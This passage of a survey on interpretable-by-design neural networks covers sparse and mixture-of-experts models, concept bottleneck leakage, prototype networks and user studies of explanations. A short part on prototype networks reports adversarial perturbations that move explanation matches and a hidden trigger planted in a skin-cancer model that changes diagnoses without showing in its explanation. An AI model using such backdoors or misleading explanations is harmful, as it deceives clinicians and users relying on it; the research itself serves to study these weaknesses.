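In mixtures of experts, the router causes a similar problem. If it sends most tokens to a few experts, those experts learn faster and the others remain nearly useless. Gao, Meng and colleagues warn that designs with very many small experts, such as MONET, are especially sensitive to this. Developers usually train routers to spread the work evenly, which may conflict with giving each expert a single recognisable job. Their survey also cites a critical assessment that found Kolmogorov–Arnold networks often become unstable as the model or the number of inputs grows.

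These problems seem easier to solve than the hardware problem, because better training methods might be enough. Companies already train very large mixtures of experts, so routing can work at large scale, at least when the experts don't have to be interpretable.

### Lost expressive power

A restriction can also prevent a network from computing something useful. This is clearest for Backpack models, because a sum of fixed vectors is poorly suited to representing words that change each other's meaning. For example, "hot dog" means a kind of food, and changing the weights on the vectors for "dog" may not be enough to express that.

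Extra width can make up for some lost expressive power. Across 35 models, Korznikov's team fitted the loss as

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per channel and K is the number of active neurons. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times wider compensates for it. The team concludes that very sparse language models may not have to predict less well.

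The formula understates how many extra neurons sparsity requires, because it compares sparse models with slightly less sparse ones. The main model, with 8 active neurons, needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model to reach the same loss. All 35 models have five layers and 256 channels and were trained on simple stories. The experiment therefore can't show how much extra width a large model would need to compensate for the same limit on active neurons when modeling law, mathematics and code.

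Weight-sparse models can also recover capability by being made wider. In both cases, the model needs more neurons to make up for lost expressive power, and the resources this takes depend on how well the hardware handles them.

Networks may also continue to mix concepts despite a restriction. Barez and colleagues describe an earlier activation function, SoLU, in which the most active neurons suppress the others. More neurons came to represent a single concept, but the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of concepts at low strength, and a later step in the network amplified them again. TopK prevents this amplification by setting the weaker activations to exactly zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues still found concepts spread over several nodes in their weight-sparse models, especially on harder tasks. They suggest that a little of this mixing may be useful to a network, and that some complex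 abilities may have no simple description.

### Borrowing from dense models

*The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, by a member of the OpenAI team, describes having to pretrain a special model as a downside of the method, which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean. The team would like to use sparse models to understand dense ones and proposed connecting the two with "bridges".

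A bridge translates activations between a dense model and a sparse one at a given layer. One part, f, converts dense activations into sparse ones, and another, g, converts them back. Training reduces

‖f(h_dense) − h_sparse‖² + ‖g(h_sparse) − h_dense‖²

after adjusting for scale. The researchers also run hybrids that start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and they penalise any difference from the dense model's output. This encourages the sparse model to work through the same intermediate steps as the dense one.

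Researchers tested this with four-layer models. They found a channel in the sparse model for the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and sent the change across the bridge to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit made the dense model treat a `return True` line as if it began with `while`, but the effect was weaker.

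For larger models, the team suggests training a bridged sparse model only on text that involves an important behaviour, such as deception, which would take less work than explaining everything. But the dense model would still produce the answers, so the sparse one would be a post-hoc explanation. Rudin's objection to imitations would then apply wherever the two models differ.

Developers could instead convert a dense model and use the converted version. B-cos language models start from pretrained models. Barez and colleagues describe similar work on attention, in which fine-tuning makes each attention head use only a few tokens while performance stays close to the original model's.

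In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, did this for weights. They replace a dense matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, chosen to minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over real activations h, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others.

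Converting all 48 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 Small to sparse form gave a loss of 3.90, which fine-tuning reduced to 3.44. A model trained as sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. Conversion used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1% of the 2.88 billion used for sparse training. This comparison excludes the text OpenAI used to train GPT-2, but anyone who already has a dense model doesn't need to repeat that training.

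On two of four tasks, the converted model's circuits were about as small as those of the model trained as sparse. On the other two, removing the circuits from the model trained as sparse had almost no effect or even helped it, while the converted model's circuits still passed the test. The result is promising, but the converted GPT-2 keeps about a third of the original weights in those matrices, far more than 1 in 1,000, and its 26.8 million nonzero weights are still only tens of millions. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3.5-27B, which has about 27 billion parameters, but they replaced only one of its matrices. Errors build up when many matrices change at once, as the loss of 3.90 before fine-tuning shows, so success with one matrix doesn't establish that the whole model could be converted.

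## Whether a built-in explanation reports what the model uses

The architecture of a self-interpretable network determines which values reach the output, but the information in those values depends on training. A concept bottleneck model can therefore pass every prediction through its named concepts and still produce a false explanation, because a concept's value may carry information that its name doesn't describe.

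### A code in the second decimal place

Suppose a bottleneck has to tell male northern cardinals from male summer tanagers, and its only concept is "red breast". Both birds have one, so the concept can't separate them and the model should be right half the time. But the concept score can be any number between 0 and 1, and the part of the network that computes it sees the whole photograph. It could learn to give cardinals 0.91 and tanagers 0.97. The last step then only has to compute

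tanager score = 100 × (red breast − 0.94)

which is −3 for a cardinal and +3 for a tanager. After the usual conversion into probabilities, the model is right with about 95% confidence both times. Anyone who reads the two explanations sees "red breast: yes" in both.

This is concept leakage, and training can reward it. Using scores of 0.91 and 0.97 instead of 1 raises the average concept loss by about 0.06, but reduces the species loss from 0.69, the loss from guessing randomly between two species, to 0.05. Concept accuracy stays at 100% because both scores count as "yes".

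Leakage also makes corrections backfire. If a birdwatcher confirms that a cardinal's breast is red and raises the red-breast score from 0.91 to 1, the tanager score becomes 6, and the model is almost certain that the bird is a tanager.

### What the 2021 experiments found

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage in the knee X-ray model by giving it only one of its ten clinical concepts at a time. For comparison, they predicted the arthritis grade from the true value of the same concept, which gave a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade, depending on the concept. The jointly trained bottleneck, which learns concepts and grades together, had an error of only 0.44 to 0.50. With all ten concepts its error was 0.42, so a single concept score already contained most of the information needed for the model's prediction.

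Models that learned the concepts first, without seeing the grades, did about as well as the true values. This suggests that joint training causes leakage, but Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can also occur without joint training. They trained a network to recognise two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five", and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two scores. The images contained no fours or fives, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". The second network should therefore have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

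The first network's task did not require it to encode whether a number is odd, but its score for "is a four" still carried some of that information. The score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary the network has learned for that concept, and this distance varies with the image's general appearance. In these data, the score closely followed the main direction in which the images differ, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

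Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another test, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When those two facts agree, they determine the label. When they differ, the label depends on the third fact, which is equally likely to be true or false, so the two facts alone allow at most 75% accuracy. Jointly trained bottlenecks exceeded 90% because their scores for the two concepts also carried information about the third fact.

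### The remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1. In the cardinal example, both scores become 1 and the code disappears. Rounded scores are called "hard" concepts, and unrounded scores are called "soft" concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) compared the two on artificial data whose concepts contain no information about the label. Soft concepts still gave high accuracy, but hard concepts reduced it to about 50%, the level expected from guessing.

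How much accuracy hard concepts lose depends on how much the concept list leaves out. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, November 2026) compared six bottleneck designs on images with 158 classes but only 40 concepts. All six got 98–99% of the concepts right, but the three hard designs identified 9–10% of the images correctly, compared with 71–75% for the three soft ones. A model that received the true concepts reached only about 12%. Hard bottlenecks therefore did nearly as well as the concepts allow, and most of the soft models' accuracy came from information that the concept names don't describe.

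Hard concept bottleneck models can recover some of the accuracy they lose relative to soft ones. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), note that ordinary bottlenecks predict each concept separately, so they can't learn that an animal with fur won't have scales. When they made a hard model predict each concept using the ones before it, its accuracy at identifying bird species rose from 79.5% to 81.7%, compared with 82.7% for the best soft model. It also predicted every concept correctly for 81% of the birds. A soft model trained with very little weight on the concepts predicted them all correctly for only 0.1% of the birds, but still identified the species correctly 82% of the time.

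Margeloiu and colleagues instead recommend independent training, in which the last step is trained on true concept values and so never learns to use extra information encoded in the predicted ones. In Koh and colleagues' original experiments, independently trained models were about four percentage points less accurate on birds than jointly trained ones. The loss of accuracy is larger when concepts are missing. In a later study, an independently trained model with 22 of the 112 bird concepts classified only 48% of the birds correctly.

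A side channel gives the missing information a path of its own. Havasi and colleagues added up to 100 unnamed yes-or-no variables beside the concepts, and this closed the accuracy gap between hard and soft models when concepts were missing. They also trained a small network to guess the unnamed variables from the named ones. Using its guesses instead of the real values shuts off the extra information, so a hospital could choose between a more accurate prediction and one that its concepts fully explain. The same network helps to estimate how complete the concept list is:

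C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here I(y; c) is the information the concepts c give about the label y, and I(y; c, x) is the information the concepts and the input x give together. If C is 1, the concepts contain everything in the input that helps predict the label. However, the unnamed variables may mean nothing to anyone. Training also took longer than for a soft model, about 19 times as long on hospital records and five to six times as long on birds, going by the times Havasi and colleagues report.

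Concept embeddings also restore accuracy, but by allowing leakage. They represent each concept with a long list of numbers instead of a single score. This list is a mix of two others, one for "present" and one for "absent". Both depend on the image, so they can carry a lot of information beyond the named concept. In the 2026 comparison, this design's predictions changed least when the researchers deleted concepts, which casts doubt on explanations that name a few concepts as the reasons for a prediction.

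Designers can also penalise the extra information during training. An early version made the concept variables uncorrelated, but Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict one concept from another's variable. Uncorrelated variables can still be closely related. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, its correlation with x² is zero, even though x determines x². Steerling-8B's independence loss has the same limitation.

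Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a stronger penalty, which pushes each variable to keep only information about its own concept. In *CBM-Bench*, their design had the highest accuracy on bird species, 74%, but it got only 72% of the concepts right, compared with 95–96% for the other designs. *CBM-Bench* still found more leakage in soft designs like this one than in hard ones.

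### Whether some leakage is harmless

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against the search for a leak-free model because concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a leak-free model can't be accurate with an incomplete list. The paper calls leakage "benign" if the representation keeps the information missing from the concept list but stores it separately from the part that changes when someone corrects a concept.

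To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, the average of

−log P(y | true concepts, everything else the model took from the input)

The extra term rewards the model for getting the label right after a correction. In a test with 22 bird concepts and 500 unnamed variables, the model trained with it named 73% of the birds correctly, compared with 48% for an independently trained bottleneck. It detected the concepts about as well as the independent one, and correcting them improved its predictions. For each species, the two models had an average of 4.3 variables in common among their five largest weights. Two independent bottlenecks with different random starts shared 4.45. Without the extra term, the model's overlap with the independent bottleneck was only 2.0.

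This is good evidence that leakage doesn't have to ruin corrections. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because the five largest weights could all belong to named concepts while 500 smaller ones together determine the predicted species. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a leak-free model trained on the same incomplete concepts can't explain more. That seems fair if the explanation shows how much of each prediction came from the unnamed part. The model in the cardinal example can't show this, because its hidden information is contained in the score for "red breast".

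### Measuring leakage

Most recent measures compare a predicted concept with its true value. The version in *CBM-Bench* is

leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

where ĉᵢ is the model's score, cᵢ is the true value and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at a concept. In the cardinal example, the true value gives no information about the species and the score gives all of it, so leakage is 1.

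The average of this measure over all concepts can still miss information that is spread over several scores. Suppose a model with two concepts gives cardinals either 0.91 on both or 0.97 on both, and gives tanagers one score of 0.91 and one of 0.97. Neither score alone predicts the species, so the measured leakage is zero, even though the two together determine it.

A low leakage score can also mean that the model doesn't use its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck, 0.098 for concept embeddings and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

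The information terms are hard to calculate for continuous scores, so researchers estimate them. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on which classifier they used for the estimate. They validated the measure mainly on artificial data, where they knew how much leakage to expect.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) avoids these estimates by starting with the concepts least related to the label. The test trains one simple classifier to predict the label from the true values of these concepts and another to predict it from the model's scores for them. If the second classifier does better, the scores contain information beyond the concepts' true values. For example, a model might store the name of a basketball team in the score for "young"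 because it helps to predict "male".

Labelling concepts automatically doesn't ensure that a model uses their meaning. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concepts to remove their meaning, which should reduce accuracy to chance if the model relies on it. Accuracy stayed well above chance for Oikarinen and colleagues' label-free bottleneck, whose concepts come from a language model, because its last step uses class information carried by the continuous concept scores.

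### Concepts inferred from the answer

A concept score can also be correct for the wrong reason. In the bird dataset, researchers used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, so if most raven photographs were annotated with black wings, all of them received that label. A network can therefore learn to recognise the species first and then infer its usual features. Its explanation would then list a crest as the reason for classifying a bird as a cardinal, even though the network had inferred the crest from the species.

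Alshami and colleagues tested models on synthetic pictures of birds in which one feature had been replaced by another. The models detected the new feature in only 28–34% of cases, which is below chance, although nearly all of them were at least 95% accurate on ordinary photographs. This fits the view that the models memorise a list of features for each species.

Maps of the image regions that affect the models' concept scores suggest the same problem. Margeloiu and colleagues found that the wing-pattern concept responded to the whole bird, whether they trained the model's parts jointly or independently. The maps come from post-hoc methods that have faults too, as the researchers acknowledge, so the replaced features are better evidence. The replaced features also show why removing leakage isn't enough, since rounding a crest score to 1 doesn't make it depend on the crest.

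### Prototypes that match for invisible reasons

ProtoPNet compares parts of a photograph with its prototypes using feature vectors, while readers compare them by eye. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether the two kinds of comparison agree.

In the first experiment, researchers used photographs of birds that the network had classified correctly and tried to move a prototype's match to the wrong place, such as from the head to the stomach. They changed pixels by at most 8 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, too little for a person to notice. For each of 200 photographs, they tried this with the five prototypes that matched best. They moved at least one match in 99.5% of the photographs on one version of the network and in 93% on another. In their examples, the network still named the right species, but its explanation now matched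 a head prototype to the bird's stomach.

The second experiment is more worrying for ordinary use because it doesn't need an attacker to design noise. The researchers compressed the training pictures for half of the species as low-quality JPEG files. Similar differences in compression could easily arise when a hospital collects scans from different sources. The networks learned to use the faint traces of compression to identify species. They were right about 80–82% of the time on test pictures compressed in the same way, but only 45–50% of the time on the originals. Similarity scores also fell sharply on uncompressed pictures that looked the same to a person. Because a compressed picture of a wing still looks like a wing, the explanations didn't reveal that the networks were using compression.

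Hoffmann and colleagues tried to fix both problems. Training on deliberately disturbed pictures reduced the first attack's success rate to 27–34%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 percentage points. For the second problem, they compressed random training pictures from every species. Accuracy on the original photographs returned to 76–78%, close to that of networks trained without compression, and the similarity scores became more stable, though not completely stable. This fix requires someone to know about the misleading clue in advance.

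Later designs change how the network learns its prototypes. PIP-Net, for example, first trains on pairs of altered versions of the same picture, so that patches that look alike to people get similar numbers. This training doesn't stop deliberate manipulation. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, made a newer prototype network classify birds with 85% accuracy by comparing them with parts of cars. They also planted a hidden trigger in a PIP-Net model for skin cancer that changed the model's diagnosis without showing up in the explanation. Someone who controls training could plant such a trigger in a model that a hospital buys.

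*Beyond Patches* (2025) measures how much accuracy a network loses when researchers remove the most important concepts from its decision. Adding a part that extracts a few clear concepts raised this loss from 4.9% to 55.6% on bird images. The test confirms that the decision depends on those concepts, but a network that relied on traces of JPEG compression could also pass it.

### Selectors and attention

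In networks such as InterpretCC, a selector picks a few pixels, words or other features as the explanation, and a predictor receives only those features. But the selector receives the whole input, and Jethani and colleagues showed in 2021 that it can encode the answer in which features it picks.

Suppose a selector may pass only one pixel to a predictor. It passes on the top left corner when the image shows a cardinal and the top right corner when it shows a tanager. Both corners show only sky, but the predictor can identify the species from the pixel's position. A text selector could likewise pick "the" from every good review and "a" from every bad one. The explanation correctly reports which words the predictor received, but the selector made the decision, and the selector remains unexplained. The same doubt applies to the routers in mixture-of-experts models.

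To stop the choice of features from encoding the answer, Jethani and colleagues train the predictor on randomly chosen parts of the input. Random choices have no connection with the answer, so the predictor never learns to decode them, and the selected features have to contain real evidence. But handling any possible selection is a harder task, so the predictor may need more capacity or lose accuracy.

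Attention weights led to a longer dispute. In 2019 Jain and Wallace found that they could often replace a text classifier's attention weights with very different ones and get almost the same prediction, so the original weights were probably not the only explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had fitted the replacements to one text at a time, whereas a real model must use one method to compute the weights for every text. They also argued that a valid explanation doesn't have to be the only one. Their reply weakens Jain and Wallace's argument but doesn't show that attention is faithful. Espinosa Zarlenga counts it among the strong evidence that attention weights don't generally reflect how a model decides. The weights show how much the model takes from each position, but earlier layers have already mixed information from other words into that position.

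### Tests that tell the failures apart

No single test detects all these problems, but several together can identify which one a model has. The table gives the expected results for three kinds of concept model.

| Test | Concepts do the work | Scores contain a code | Side path does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace concept scores with true values | Accuracy rises | Accuracy may fall | Little changes |
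| Remove the side path or residual | Little changes | Little changes | Accuracy collapses |
| Train with shuffled concepts | Accuracy falls to chance | Accuracy stays above chance | Accuracy stays high |
| Retrain from new random starts | Similar concepts matter | The code may change | Weights on concepts may change |

Each test has weaknesses. Supplying true concept values can improve predictions even if the model normally infers its concepts from the species, so researchers also need to change the feature in the image and check whether the concept score changes too. Setting a residual to zero may lower accuracy simply because the model was never trained with a zero there. Replacing it with a typical value for the same concepts, as Havasi and colleagues do, is safer.

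A test that expects random concepts to bring a sound model down to chance is fair only if those concepts are unrelated to the input. Mahinpei and colleagues also invented 100 concepts by drawing random boundaries through a set of digit images. These concepts meant nothing to people, but their true values still predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78% accuracy, and soft scores for them reached 92%. A bottleneck can therefore perform well even if its concepts are meaningless. But such concepts would not make a fair test, because they still carry information about the digit.

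Retraining a model gives the least direct evidence of whether its explanation reports what it uses. Two faithful models can weigh concepts differently because of the Rashomon effect, and every new run on the JPEG data would probably learn the same misleading clue. A more informative test for prototypes is to alter the image in ways people ignore and check that the matches don't change. For selectors, researchers can check whether a predictor trained on random selections gives the same answer from the chosen features.

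### When the measure becomes the target

Steerling-8B trains on concept labels and an independence loss, and many other designs also train on some measure of interpretability. Such training may improve a model's score without making the model more interpretable. A model could detect concepts accurately and keep them uncorrelated while computing its output from something else, as ECBM does despite its near-zero leakage. Training can also remove the visible signs of a problem without fixing it, which would be worse than having no measure.

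Madsen and colleagues reply that people can check the explanations by strengthening or suppressing a concept and seeing whether the text changes as the explanation implies. A model would fail this test if its concepts were only labels that had no effect on the text.

This answers the simplest version of the objection, but developers can also train a network to respond to interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no training on concept detection, chose 22 of its neurons and overwrote them with the true values of bird concepts during training. Afterwards, setting those neurons to the true values improved the network's predictions. Without these corrections, the neurons matched their concepts only loosely, with an average AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and the bottlenecks in the same study reached about 0.94. The network had learned to respond to corrections, which is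 useful, but its unedited neurons would have made a poor explanation.

An intervention shows what happens after someone changes a concept, but an explanation is usually about an unaltered prediction. The check is therefore stronger if it tests both whether changing the input changes the concepts' activations and whether changing those activations changes the output, using changes that were not part of training. For Steerling-8B, a tester could rewrite a passage about tenancy law to concern employment law, check that the two concepts' activations change accordingly, and then restore the old activations to see whether the model returns to words about tenants. The tester would have to leave the residual and the unnamed concepts as they are in the new passage, since restoring those too could be enough to bring back the words about tenants.

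## Whether built-in explanations help people

Linear models are good for testing whether faithful explanations help people. Their coefficients fully describe how they compute predictions, so a poor result can't be due to an unfaithful explanation.

### House prices with the coefficients on show

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone who had a model saw practically the same predictions. Depending on the group, the model used either all eight facts or only two (number of bathrooms and square footage), and its coefficients were either visible or hidden.

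In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten New York apartments and then worked through twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed the model's prediction, saw it, and then estimated the selling price themselves. People who could see the coefficients of a two-coefficient model guessed its predictions most accurately, but people who could see all the coefficients of an eight-coefficient model guessed least accurately, worse than people who saw none.

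Being able to predict the model didn't lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to copy its predictions. Participants who saw the two-coefficient model said they were slightly more confident in it, but they strayed from its predictions as much as those with the hidden eight-feature model did.

The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the coefficients, including the one that caused this mistake, corrected it less than people who couldn't. On the other apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with any version of the model did worse than people with no model.

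A second experiment with prices cut to a tenth gave the same pattern. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those with visible coefficients then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people also saw a note pointing out the odd apartments, and the harm from visible coefficients essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients overloaded people, who then overlooked the bathrooms. A warning is easy to add, but somebody has to build the part that recognises odd cases. The participants were laypeople, and an estate agent might have noticed three bathrooms without help.

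### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested visual explanations with 950 people, 50 for each study. They compared four methods on bird photographs. Three have built-in explanations: ProtoPNet, ProtoTree (a decision tree that branches by comparing the image with prototypes) and BagNet (which adds up evidence from small patches). The fourth, GradCAM, is a post-hoc method that draws a heatmap of the important regions. The researchers hid the species names so people had to rely on the explanations.

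In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. The last column is the difference between the other two columns.

| Method | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| GradCAM (post-hoc) | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

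With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. For catching errors, the gap between how often people believed correct predictions and how often they believed wrong ones matters more. On photographs of birds, this gap was larger with ProtoPNet and BagNet than with the post-hoc heatmaps. But on photographs of everyday objects, it was 15.6 percentage points with GradCAM and only 1.6 with BagNet. The advantage on birds therefore can't be attributed to built-in explanations in general.

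In the main task, people saw four candidate species, each with its explanation, and picked the correct one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. When the model was right, people succeeded 71.2% of the time with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. GradCAM and BagNet helped less when the model was wrong, which is when people most needed help. Success rates fell to 26.4% with GradCAM and 32.0% with BagNet. Kim and colleagues didn't run this version with the prototype networks.

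BagNet's result is odd because its visual explanation is very simple. The network chooses the species whose heatmap shows the most evidence. Yet people asked which species BagNet had chosen were right only 50.4% of the time when its prediction was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong. The heatmaps for the leading candidates probably looked too much alike.

Kim and colleagues also asked people how similar the matched image parts looked. The correlation between these ratings and ProtoTree's own similarity scores was 0.06, and ProtoPNet's scores did not agree significantly with people's ratings either. This fits Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that such networks can match image parts for reasons people cannot see.

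People still wanted the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones. They were willing to give up that much accuracy for explanations that, judging by how many errors they missed, mostly didn't help them.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that this test was unfair to prototype networks because it hid the similarity scores, grouped the prototypes by species, which many of these networks don't do, and asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities. The objection has some force, but Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because of their pilot studies, where ProtoTree's 511 branching points and up to ten decision steps overwhelmed participants. In the main study, people made only the last two decisions. If people can't follow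 the full explanation, a fairer test of it wouldn't necessarily give a better result.

### How many concepts people can handle

A concept bottleneck avoids the problem of invisible similarity by using words, but people then have to check whether each concept is present. In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how this gets harder as the list of concepts grows. They gave 125 people photographs of scenes and a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts to mark as present or absent. The interface turned the marks into scores for four possible classes, using a weighted sum like the one in a concept bottleneck. A fourth group saw ten example images per class instead of concepts.

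| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

People took almost three times as long with 32 concepts as with 8, and were no better at predicting the model's answer. The study used only images for which the correct concepts lead to the model's answer, so anyone who marked every concept correctly would have scored 100%. People got a third of the predictions wrong because they misjudged what was in the images.

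When people could trade simplicity against correctness, 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying under 32. Even that limit seems high, since recognition had already dropped by more than ten points between 8 and 16 concepts. The original concept bottleneck model for birds far exceeds it, with 112 concepts.

Steerling-8B can use up to 160 concepts for a single token, 32 named and 128 unnamed. That is five times the recommended limit of 32, which the named concepts alone can reach. Users will usually ask about a passage rather than one token. Madsen and colleagues explain a passage by adding up each concept's contributions over all the passage's tokens, so the number of different concepts can rise well above 160.

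Some concept-based models rank their concepts and display only the largest contributions, which keeps the list short. The explanation is then partial, and the reader needs to know how much of the output the omitted concepts account for. Skimming a ranked list is also faster than marking every concept as present or absent in a photograph, so the two tasks are only loosely comparable. But a person who wants to catch a wrong concept still has to check the items, which people found hard.

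### Corrections by computers and corrections by people

Papers on concept bottlenecks often report tests of "human intervention" in which no people take part. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raises accuracy on ImageNet from 81.74% to 87.06% by strengthening every concept that the dataset's labels mark as present. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds the top concept of the true class to each image's caption and gains 12.2 to 13.8 points on the classes its model most often gets wrong. Someone who could supply that concept would almost know the answer already. These tests show that the models respond to correct information, but not that people would provide it.

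Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, let people make the corrections. In one experiment, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. In the other, 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow. The bottlenecks had only six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Everyone classified ten items. The researchers made sure the model was right about eight of them and didn't tell people how they were doing.

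| Help from the model | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people can edit | 83% | 83% |

In both tasks, people given concepts from a concept bottleneck model did significantly better than people working alone, and slightly better than the model's 80%. In the sparrow task, giving people only the label did not significantly improve their performance.

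It is less clear that the concepts add anything to the label, since the overall differences of two to four points between people who saw both and people who saw only the label weren't significant. Two narrower comparisons favour the concepts. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. In the sparrow task, people who edited at least one concept averaged 86%, compared with 79% for the label-only group. Both results only just reach significance (p = 0.047 and 0.049). The second also leaves out the 30 of 86 people who never edited a concept, so the gap may partly reflect effort. Bogani and colleagues doubt that effort explains the whole gap, because leaving out people who never edited a concept made no difference in the email task.

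People changed wrong concepts more often than right ones, but they changed only 33% of the wrong concepts for sparrows and 22% for emails, and they also changed 5% and 9% of the right ones. Suppose the model gets one of its six concepts wrong. At these rates, people would change the wrong concept 0.33 times per sparrow picture on average and right ones 0.25 times. For emails the figures are 0.22 and 0.45, so people would change more right concepts than wrong ones. Some of these edits were probably experiments to see what the model would do, and whether an email creates time pressure is a matter of opinion. Even so, people's edits were much less accurate than the simulated corrections, which are always right.

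Editing also made people a little more sceptical. Overall trust didn't differ between the groups, but people who used editing rated the model as less able to beat a human novice. Their scepticism may be healthy, since they had looked more closely at the model's mistakes.

An earlier study, *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), found less benefit. In it, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology used a concept bottleneck model with 22 clinical concepts, and 104 laypeople used a blackjack adviser. The explanations brought people's choices closer to the model's but didn't significantly improve their accuracy, and people sometimes trusted the model when they shouldn't have. The skin model was right about only 70% of the images in the study, so agreeing with it more isn't necessarily an improvement.

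The evidence is limited. Each blackjack group had 13 people. All 12 dermatologists were given the concepts and could edit them, so there was no comparison group, and five never made an edit.

Bogani and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks help most when people are unsure of the answer, can easily see whether a concept is present, and are willing to interact with the model. A recommender system that Furby and colleagues describe suggests that it also helps when people know something the model doesn't. Its users edited the concepts behind suggested documents, which improved the accuracy of the recommendations by 20 to 47%. Their corrections are likely to be good because people know which documents they want better than any model does, an advantage that a layperson comparing two similar sparrows lacks.

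### Clinicians

The most encouraging result for prototypes comes from medicine. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022) reports that clinicians classified EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, better with help from a network that compares each recording with prototypes. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2025) concludes from its own user study that a related design's reasoning about abnormal spikes matches clinical intuition.

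An experiment with clinicians on a real task is stronger evidence than one with laypeople identifying birds. But a medical study also needs a comparison group of clinicians who see the same predictions without prototypes, because the predicted label alone raised accuracy by five or six points in the email and sparrow experiments. Without that group, any improvement could have come from the predictions rather than the prototypes.

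How much an explanation helps can depend on its form and on the user's experience. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to features of the image they were reading than with prototype-based ones. It also cites Gaube and colleagues, who found that less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations, while experts got no significant benefit. It is therefore risky to generalise from trainees to consultants, or the other way round.

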